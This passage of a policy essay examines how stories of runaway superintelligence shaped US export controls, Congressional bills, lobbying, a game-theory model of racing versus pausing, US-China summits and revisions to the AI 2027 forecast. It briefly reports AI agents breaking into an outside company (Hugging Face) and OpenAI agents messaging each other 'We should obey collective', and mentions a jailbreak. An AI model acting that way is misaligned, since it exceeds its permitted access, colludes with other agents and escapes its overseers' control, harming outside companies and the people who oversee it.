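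Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further with one company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter to Anthropic that required a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models, the first time the government had applied export controls to AI models in this way. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

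In late June the department let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) called the original 12 June order part of an "ad hoc regulatory regime". DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The order fails the test on wording because it doesn't mention superintelligence, self-improvement or loss of control. Its section on crime concerns people who use AI to break into computers, not AI that does so on its own initiative. A reader of *AI 2027* might still see the scenario coming true, because national security officials are taking an interest in a company's newest model.

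Concern about models' hacking ability explains the order much better. Before the order, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that plans to review models ahead of release appeared to be a response to Mythos. The law firm King & Spalding also notes that the order followed growing attention to what frontier models could do in cyberattacks. Officials could worry about a model that finds weaknesses in bank and hospital software without believing in an intelligence explosion.

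The cause of the recall is less clear because the government didn't publish its directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* offers two possible explanations, neither of which involves a runaway machine. It reports that Amazon had apparently told officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and that relations between the government and Anthropic were already so bad that the motive might have been dislike of the company.

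The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, too late to explain any of this, but it could have affected what came next. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says the administration reportedly finished the details of its voluntary framework in early August but kept them secret. By then officials knew that AI agents had attacked an outside company. Outsiders and most of the staff whose work the framework governs can't check whether it deals with that danger.

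The administration had been divided about how far to go. Just Security reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". In May, Trump dropped a draft order hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), the version he signed in June was almost the same. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the approach volatile and said it undercut global safety.

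The framework also has a gap in how it covers self-improving AI, and California's law partly fills it. The 30 days of access come before a company shares its model with others, so a laboratory that kept its best model to itself and used it to build the next one would have no release to report.

### A call for prohibition, and three bills

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute later reported in its newsletter that the statement had almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

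Three proposals in Congress used the word "superintelligence" around this time. One of them came before the statement, so the statement can't be credited with all three.

| Proposal | Date | What it would do | What it does about superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced 29 September 2025 | Require federal testing of advanced AI before deployment | Seeks evidence on whether it is coming and options for controlling or preventing it |
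| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Introduced 25 March 2026 | Stop work on new and upgraded AI data centres until Congress passes certain laws | Quotes the call for a prohibition but doesn't impose one |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Announced 3 September 2026 | Pause advanced AI until a new regulator has rules in place | Bans it permanently |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the testing bill 23 days before the statement appeared. The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) defines superintelligence in terms closer to Good's argument than anything else in these documents. To qualify, an AI must match or exceed people at most tasks, work on its own for long periods, and be potentially able to "modify or enhance its own functions" in ways that could escape human control.

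The bill would fine developers at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in testing or for deploying a model without taking part. Officials would have to report on several dangerous abilities, including the ability to automate AI development, and propose ways of managing superintelligence, which could include nationalization. The bill is the only one of the three that would directly measure recursive self-improvement. MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, reviewed it favourably in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). Their bestseller had come out 13 days before the bill, leaving very little time for anyone to draft a bill inspired by it, though the senators could have met the same ideas years earlier.

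The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is far too broad. It includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, such as a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200. Officials who had to count such cases would struggle to find the dangerous ones.

Senator Bernie Sanders's data centre bill makes warnings about AI catastrophe part of a broader complaint about jobs and electricity bills. The findings in the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quote both the pause letter and the call for a prohibition, and list ten business leaders and scientists under the heading of catastrophic consequences. Six of the ten entries are about automating people's work, and only the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's gives a probability that AI will wipe people out. The moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws on the safety of AI products,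 on sharing the gains with workers and on electricity bills, among other things.

*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) also combines immediate concerns about AI with the fear of runaway AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez talked about surveillance, deepfakes and electricity prices before she mentioned "existential harm". More than 100 communities had already adopted their own moratoriums. This evidence suggests that the measure grew out of voters' anger, and that its sponsors used the runaway story as part of their case for it.

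Sanders and Representative Greg Casar next proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence. They announced it on 3 September 2026, five days before the Coxon thread, so the thread did not prompt it. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gives recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as the reason and quotes messages that OpenAI's agents sent each other, such as "We should obey collective". Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved.

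The incidents are a serious rival explanation, and they account for when Sanders proposed a ban, but not for why he chose a ban. The agents at OpenAI were not superintelligent, and a legislator who had heard only about the break-in might have proposed stricter rules for isolating AI during tests. Sanders had also quoted the call for a prohibition in March, four months before the break-in. Most likely, he already had the idea of a ban from the statement and its supporters, and the incidents persuaded him it was time to propose it.

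The definition of superintelligence has a different source, an earlier proposal by Hawley and Blumenthal. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary by Sanders and Casar, applies the term to AI that exhibits, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Hawley and Blumenthal used the same phrase about modification, but they also required self-modification and long-term autonomy. The new proposal drops both requirements and adds systems able to plan and carry out the overthrow of humanity.

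As a result, the ban would cover human-level AI, which Urban's tiers and most other schemes place below superintelligence. It might also cover some models that existed when Sanders announced it, depending on how a court read "a broad range". The proposal is stricter than the earlier statement, which asked for a prohibition only on superintelligence and allowed for it to end.

ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would deprive Americans of medical breakthroughs and lower prices. Axios said it was unclear how much support the proposal would get. By early December, Congress had passed none of the three.

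### Who paid to carry the story

Critics say the direct route was open mainly to people with rich backers. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of Horizon fellows. The Horizon Institute for Public Service placed these fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies, where some worked on AI policy. In December, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organization, had received more than $15 million from the foundation that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and that RAND staff had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI.

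Critics complain that a small group with an unusual fear of extinction gained access to government that civil rights groups and ordinary voters lacked. The complaint deserves serious attention even from people who share the fear, because a congressional office that can't afford its own AI expert will find it hard to notice when an expert provided for free has a point of view.

Defenders reply that industry spent far more. CNBC, using figures from the research group OpenSecrets, counted more than 450 organizations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 in 2022. Together they spent $957 million on federal lobbying in 2023, about 50 times the two grants combined.

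That ratio is much less reliable than it looks, because the $957 million covers everything those organizations lobbied about, including taxes and drug prices, and nobody knows what share went to AI. If 2% did, AI lobbying came to about $19 million, roughly the same as the grants. The grants don't measure lobbying either, because they paid for research and salaries, and RAND's covered biosecurity too. Campaign money allows a firmer comparison. The super PAC Leading the Future alone started with about $100 million in backing.

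Companies took different sides. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, for example, while all eight opponents listed in the Senate's analysis were business or trade groups. Some of the loudest warnings about superintelligence came from executives whose companies were trying to build it, so a minister could hear the story of runaway AI from an industry lobbyist.

The clearest trace of the funded experts' influence is the computing threshold in Biden's order, which required reports on models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the same phrase appears in SB 53 and in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. Legislators from both parties evidently found the threshold useful, whatever they thought of the people who first proposed such limits.

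A threshold based on training compute suits self-improving AI rather badly. If AI finds better ways to train AI, each new model can do more with the same amount of computing, and a dangerous one could eventually fall below the threshold. California has partly planned for this by requiring its Department of Technology to review the definition every year from 2027, but a yearly review would be too slow in a fast takeoff.

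## How the same stories can speed up a race

Hawley and Blumenthal responded to the idea of superintelligence with a bill to test for it. Another legislator could hear the same story and vote for money to build it before China does. The argument that warnings backfire in this way has five steps:

1. Superintelligence will give decisive power to whoever builds it first.
2. A country that comes second will be at the winner's mercy, even if the technology works safely.
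3. No country can be sure that its rivals will hold back.
4. So each country should hurry, and should treat safety work that slows it down as a cost.
5. Anyone who persuades a government of step 1 therefore gives it a reason to hurry.

Step 1 assumes that the builder stays in control, but in most runaway stories the builder loses control. A reader who accepts the whole story has no reason to want to finish first, because the winner dies with everyone else. However, the warning makes the machine more attractive to readers who believe it would be powerful but don't believe it would escape.

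### *AI 2027* as a story about China

*AI 2027* is easy to read as a cautionary tale about losing to China, and some critics read it that way. China's theft of an American model drives much of the plot. The critics pointed out that only the American AI might turn out to be safe, which makes AI safety and an American victory the same goal. Even in the ending where OpenBrain slows down, the president first gives it the computing power of its American competitors to protect the country's lead.

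A footnote in the scenario says that it does not recommend these events and was written in the hope of preventing them. But Vance, who had read it, answered a question about a pause by asking whether China would pause too. Critics took this as proof that the warning had failed. Others replied that Washington had wanted for a decade to beat China, so it was progress for a vice president to discuss a pause at all. Vance already opposed heavy regulation before he read the scenario, so it can't be the source of that view, though it may have given him another reason to hold it.

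### Calls for a Manhattan Project

Some writers openly used these stories to argue for racing. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that predicted an intelligence explosion and a decisive military advantage for whoever led it. He expected the US government to take over the development of advanced AI, and argued that a comfortable lead over China would leave time for safety work.

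That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The timing and wording are consistent with the story having influenced the recommendation. But the commission's job is to report on competition with China, so it had a reason to propose a race regardless of Aschenbrenner.

Opponents used the story's premises against the proposal. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race makes great-power war and loss of control more likely. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned the same year that a rival would sabotage such a project rather than wait to lose.

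President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, borrowing the comparison with the Manhattan Project but applying it to scientific research. The government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as a partnership of 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and national laboratories.

Race talk damaged safety rules more directly a few weeks later. *Trump's AI executive order is about 'wokeness,' not national security* (Barry, 2026) describes an order that cited a "race with adversaries" as a reason to challenge state AI laws in court and threaten states' funding. Barry thinks the administration's policy on chip exports contradicts its talk of competing with China. If he is right, the race was partly a pretext, and governments can find such pretexts without a story about superintelligence.

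### Founders who were afraid

The best evidence for the backfire argument comes from the founders of the AI labs. In 2015, Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence. That May, he wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The two co-founded OpenAI that December. In 2023, Altman credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

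Some people worried about AI's dangers have founded AI companies, adding competitors to the race. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and the company justifies its work as a bet that it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than careless ones.

Founders have a motive to say they acted out of fear for humanity, since that sounds nobler than ambition. Neural networks were also improving quickly by 2012, so large companies would probably have pursued general AI anyway. Still, the founders' testimony is specific, and some of it was private when written. It is good evidence that fear of superintelligence influenced who built the leading systems, but weaker evidence that those systems were built sooner because of it.

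### Does talk of danger bring in money?

Critics such as Richard Seymour in *Jacobin* go further and treat talk of extinction as a way to attract investment. Some evidence for this comes from investors who were themselves worried about extinction. In 2021, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded research on existential risk, led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million.

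It is much harder to show that warnings attract ordinary investors. Microsoft announced its multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, before either the pause letter or the extinction statement, so neither can explain that investment. Swoboda and colleagues attributed the boom to ChatGPT, but they too argued the point without measuring it.

In theory, a warning about superintelligence could either attract or deter investors. They may take it as a sign that the product could be immensely powerful, but it also makes strict regulation more likely, and they would earn nothing if humanity went extinct. To find out which effect is stronger, a researcher could give professional investors the same company prospectus with and without such a warning, and ask what they would pay for the shares. Share prices in the hour after an unexpected warning would be a rougher test. Without evidence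 of this kind, the claim that warnings help sell shares remains a guess.

### When stopping is the selfish choice

The backfire argument assumes that racing serves a country's interests. After the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that stopping alone would give China an enormous advantage. It pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and over $53 billion in investment.

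Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reply in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* by using game theory to work out when a purely selfish country would choose a moratorium. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute and so have a stake in the answer, but the paper includes the formulas, which anyone can check.

In the model, two countries each choose to race or pause. If a country that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of losing control of the technology, which is a catastrophe for both. If a country that paused wins, there is none. Four quantities determine the best choice:

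- The capability gap (Δ) is how far one country is ahead.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, where coming second costs nothing, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control (C) is measured against the value of a safe win, which counts as 1.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) is how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence.

Call a country's chance of winning P, its own safety level s and its rival's safety level r. Safety is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. The country's expected payoff is:

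P × [s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − P) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Racing lowers s but raises P. With two equal countries and σ at 0.1, P is 50% for each if both race or both pause, but 82% for a country that races while its rival pauses.

The formulas give two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, a country prefers to pause as long as its rival does. Above the higher one, it prefers to pause even if its rival races. For equal countries, they work out as follows:

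| Setting | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Smaller prize, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

Below both thresholds, the two countries race, even if they expect it to end badly. Roussel and colleagues call this Preemption. Between the thresholds, in what they call Trust, each country will pause only if it expects the other to. Above both thresholds, in Safe Harmony, both countries pause. When one country is well ahead, Subversion is also possible, where the leader pauses and the country behind races to catch up.

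### Two countries and three levels of risk

Roussel and colleagues hold the chance of losing control at 15% and vary the harm it would do. Public arguments are more often about the chance, so the following example fixes the harm at 5 and varies the chance. The two countries are equal, the winner takes all, and a country that races against a paused rival wins 80% of the time.

At a 2% risk, a country that races alone can expect 0.8 × (0.98 − 0.02 × 5), or about 0.70. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

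| What the two countries do | 2% risk | 10% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This country races, its rival pauses | 0.70 | 0.32 | −0.64 |
| This country pauses, its rival races | 0.12 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| Both race | 0.39 | −0.05 | −1.15 |

At 2%, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both countries race and get 0.39 each, though each would get 0.50 if both paused. At 30%, pausing is better whatever the rival does. A country that pauses against a racing rival still has a 20% chance of winning safely, and its pause cuts the overall risk of catastrophe from 30% to 24%. At 10%, the best choice is to copy the rival, so each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

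The switches come at 6.25% and 20%, so the choice of estimate matters a great deal. Roussel and colleagues note that median expert forecasts of extinction are often about 5%, and they chose 15% to include other catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of control. In this example, a government that put the risk at 5% would race, but at 15% it would pause if it trusted its rival to do the same.

The model also makes a lone moratorium look better than it would be in the real world, because a country that "pauses" behaves like one that develops AI slowly and safely, so it can still win. If pausing meant stopping completely, a country that stopped alone would have no chance of winning and wouldn't reduce the danger, since its rival would build the same risky machine. A country facing a rival that races would then do better to race too, even at a 30% risk. If both stop, each gets 0, and neither gains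 by breaking the agreement once the risk is above about 17%. So a real ban could hold between selfish countries, but each would need a way to check that the other had stopped.

Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications. They treat each country as a single decision-maker that chooses only once. They also leave out third countries, whose presence would probably make a pause harder to sustain. They also think governments are becoming more afraid of losing control. Most of their evidence, such as Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit, dates from 2023 and 2024, and Trump has since rescinded the order.

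### What each part of the story changes

A runaway story can push these numbers in opposite directions at once:

| Part of the story | What it changes | Pushes a country towards |
|---|---|---|
| The first to build it will rule the world | Winner's advantage rises | Racing |
| The machine escapes its makers | Chance of losing control rises | Pausing |
| Everyone dies | Cost of losing control rises | Pausing |
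| It is close, and we know how to build it | Uncertainty falls | Racing |
| Our rival is only months behind | Gap shrinks | Racing, for the leader |
| Our rival will never stop | Expectation of the rival's choice | Racing, at middling levels of risk |

In the two-country example, halving the winner's advantage lowers the risk needed for a stable mutual pause from 6.25% to 3.1%, and doubling the harm from a catastrophe lowers it to 3.4%. A writer who wants governments to stop could therefore help about as much by playing down the winner's advantage as by depicting a worse disaster. *AI 2027* contains the elements in every row of the table, which helps explain why careful readers drew opposite lessons from it.

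The public may not react as the governments in the model do. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave Americans different messages about AI and China, then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. Only people who had read about the dangers of an arms race favoured cooperation over investment. The others agreed with both about equally, apparently seeing no conflict between them. This suggests that talk of a race doesn't automatically make people hostile to cooperation, but the experiment predates ChatGPT and didn't ask about domestic safety rules.

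Later evidence is limited. The two small experiments on cooperation over superintelligent AI were inconclusive, and polls can't show how voters respond when a politician tells them to choose between controlling AI and beating China. An experiment could give people the same story about runaway AI, with and without a Chinese rival, then ask their views on both a law requiring AI testing and a Manhattan Project for AI.

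### Washington and Shenzhen, 2026

On 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. He also warned, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), of a national security risk if Chinese companies pulled ahead, which is a reason to race.

Trump took up the second. According to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he told reporters the next day that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", and that "whoever wins AI wins". In the model's terms, he put the chance of losing control near zero and the winner's advantage near one, the combination most likely to produce a race. But he had spoken of winning an AI race since at least July 2025, so he didn't get the idea from the September warnings, which also didn't change his mind.

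Less than two weeks later, Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington, and the two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Some of the results had firmer support than others:

| Result | Who announced it | What stayed unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for AI incidents, September | Both governments | What counts as an incident |
| A regular dialogue on risks and benefits, September | The White House, while China spoke of using existing "dialogue mechanisms" | What the dialogue could decide |
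| A shared term, "super intelligence", September | The White House | Whether China had agreed |
| "Minimum guardrails", November | Reported after the Shenzhen meeting | What they are |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI, November | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | How it would work |

The incident channel is the most solid item. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* attributes it to both governments, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained what notice each side would give the other. In the model, such a channel would be most useful when risk is moderate and each country needs evidence about the other's intentions. News of a serious escape could also raise both governments' estimates of the danger at the same time.

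The military understanding is weaker. Lawder and Chiacu (2026) rely on Bessent's account in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, and Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. It also concerns soldiers' use of AI, so two countries could follow it perfectly while their companies raced to build self-improving systems.

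Neither government stopped competing. On 26 September, the day after the White House released its summary of the summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) also quotes his reason for keeping the two countries' work separate: "we're leading by a lot". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the dialogue must not drift toward global governance (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Washington tightened its limits on chip exports shortly before the Shenzhen meeting (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

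In Roussel and colleagues' model, a large lead is a poor reason to race. Suppose the winner takes all, σ is 0.1, and the leader would win 90% of the time if both countries made the same choice. The leader should then pause, whatever its rival does, once losing control would be about as bad as a safe win would be good. The country behind would keep racing against a paused leader until losing control was nearly four times as bad. If the gap was as Trump described it, the model implies that China had more reason to race than the United States.

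On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The American government now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, not only the kind Bostrom meant. Trump had complained in 2025 that he couldn't stand the word "artificial", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*. The government's new website uses the new term for data centres and school lessons, under the slogan "America is in a race for Super Intelligence".

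China kept the term "AI". Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who respected the American choice but didn't adopt it. In Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), foreign minister Wang Yi described an agreement to prevent the misuse of "AI". Xi said in Washington that AI must always remain under human control, which is closer to the runaway story than the American term is. In Shenzhen the two presidents discussed superintelligence but, by Trump's account, didn't discuss how to define it.

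A ban on superintelligence needs an agreed definition of the term, but an incident channel doesn't, since a dangerous escape would be worth reporting under any name. Four weeks before Trump's order, Sanders and Casar proposed permanently outlawing superintelligence, which in the administration's new vocabulary would mean outlawing AI.

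## What missed dates and rival stories do to credibility

*AI 2027* has a year in its title, so readers can easily check its timing. In November 2025, seven months after publication, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now said "around 2030". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, told readers they could rest more easily. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods".

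Krishnan's reaction suggests that forecasters can lose policymakers' trust when they move a date. But the wording comes from Marcus, who had called the scenario "a work of fiction" from the start.

### A forecast that moved twice

Much of the coverage confused the most likely single year for AGI's arrival with the median, the point by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. The year in the title was the most likely single year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 45% later or never. The most likely single year is 2027, but the median falls in 2030.

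AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the medians of Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental tasks:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
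| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The team released a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, and newspapers covered it in January. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom" and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Such stories compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the new model's output. The 2034 figure apparently came from the project's website, which by default showed results based on Lifland's assumptions. Kokotajlo's own median had moved by about two and a half years.

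The Irish Examiner and The Independent quoted Kokotajlo saying that his team's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published", which should have made their editors suspicious. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "Leading AI Doomsayer" in the line below its headline, though the article acknowledged that 2027 had never been certain.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) deserve some of the blame. They admit that they hadn't reported their medians very prominently, and they added a plain explanation to the front page of *AI 2027* only on 22 November 2025, after millions of people had heard the title.

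In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then made Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, moving it from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The correction spread less widely than news of the delay had. On 12 October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2034.

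Four weeks later the team's forecast was back at 2027. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

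They now think an AI that can replace the world's best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

This forecast also has good critics. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would account for part of the acceleration. Tadepalli distrusts informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep its latest models rather than return to an older one, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

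His other main objection is that automating AI research doesn't guarantee superintelligence, which may need data from fields where answers are slow to collect. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also separates automation from what follows it. He moved strongly towards expecting earlier automation, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion afterwards.

The team's full headline, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", leaves out the probabilities and the condition about a slowdown, repeating the mistake that caused the original trouble. If 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, newspapers could report a second postponement with more justification than they had for the first.

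### How the scenario compares with events

People can already check many of the claims in *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable quantities progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace in the first year, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. At 75%, something the scenario places 12 months after publication happens after 16. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) widened the estimate to 70–90% and graded part of 2026.

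| Claim in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| An AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Coding automation dominates early 2026 | "Very on-point", by the team's own grading |
| China's government merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
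| More people name AI as the most important problem | No change in the survey the team used |

The team called the last of these its biggest predictive error. Its members spend their days thinking about AI, and they overestimated how much the public would. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* shows that they had thought their forecast was modest. In the scenario, 4% of people name AI in a Gallup poll in 2027, and the team pointed out that climate change had recently scored only 1%.

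The team graded its own predictions, and the scores depend on the method. Averaging the 2025 results by category gave a pace of 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. To its credit, the team preferred the less flattering method.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts were closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

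Todd also criticizes his own forecasts. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, found by its AI agents. Even *AI 2027* underestimated how much AI companies would earn, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest one in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

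Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which made the popular video of *AI 2027*, and he chose which forecasts to score. But the misses were so large that it is hard to attribute them to his selection. Anyone who dropped *AI 2027* in January for the superforecasters' numbers ended up less accurate on most of the forecasts Todd checked.

None of this shows whether the scenario's endings are right. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people something specific to examine. If a story has ten independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11%. A good record on revenue and coding is some reason to take the team's next forecasts of them seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, which nobody has had a chance to observe.

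### What false alarms do to trust

Weather forecasters have worried for decades that false alarms damage their credibility, because roughly three out of four American tornado warnings are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with higher false-alarm rates. A one-standard-deviation increase in that rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths, presumably because people had stopped taking shelter.

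The result was different for hurricanes. In 1996, officials told residents of the South Carolina coast to evacuate for two storms, both of which came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) found that the first false alarm had little effect on whether people left for the second storm. Residents could follow each hurricane on television for days, so they may have seen the false alarm as a near miss, whereas a false tornado warning would have looked like a mistake.

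Experiments suggest that being open about uncertainty could be a remedy, and that it need not reduce trust much. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had people decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Very frequent false alarms reduced trust, but cutting them slightly made little difference. Giving people the probability of freezing improved their decisions. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that putting a numerical range around a figure lowered trust in it only slightly.

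The advice about probabilities carries over well to AI, probably better than anything else here, since a range of dates is easy to print.

The death figures don't apply well to an intelligence explosion, which would happen once, whereas someone in Oklahoma hears many tornado warnings and learns how often they come true. The date in the title also hasn't passed yet, so the public has so far seen a revised forecast, not a failed one.

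A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. The November forecast assumes that nobody slows AI down. If governments or companies do, and 2027 ends without incident, critics will say the danger was imaginary, as many people said about the Year 2000 computer bug after programmers had spent years fixing it.

Public interest continued after the "postponement." Ten months after Marcus announced it, Kokotajlo was on Joe Rogan's podcast and the Coxon thread was reaching more people than any earlier warning. But nobody seems to have measured whether the people who heard about the delay trust such forecasts less.

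### AI as a normal technology

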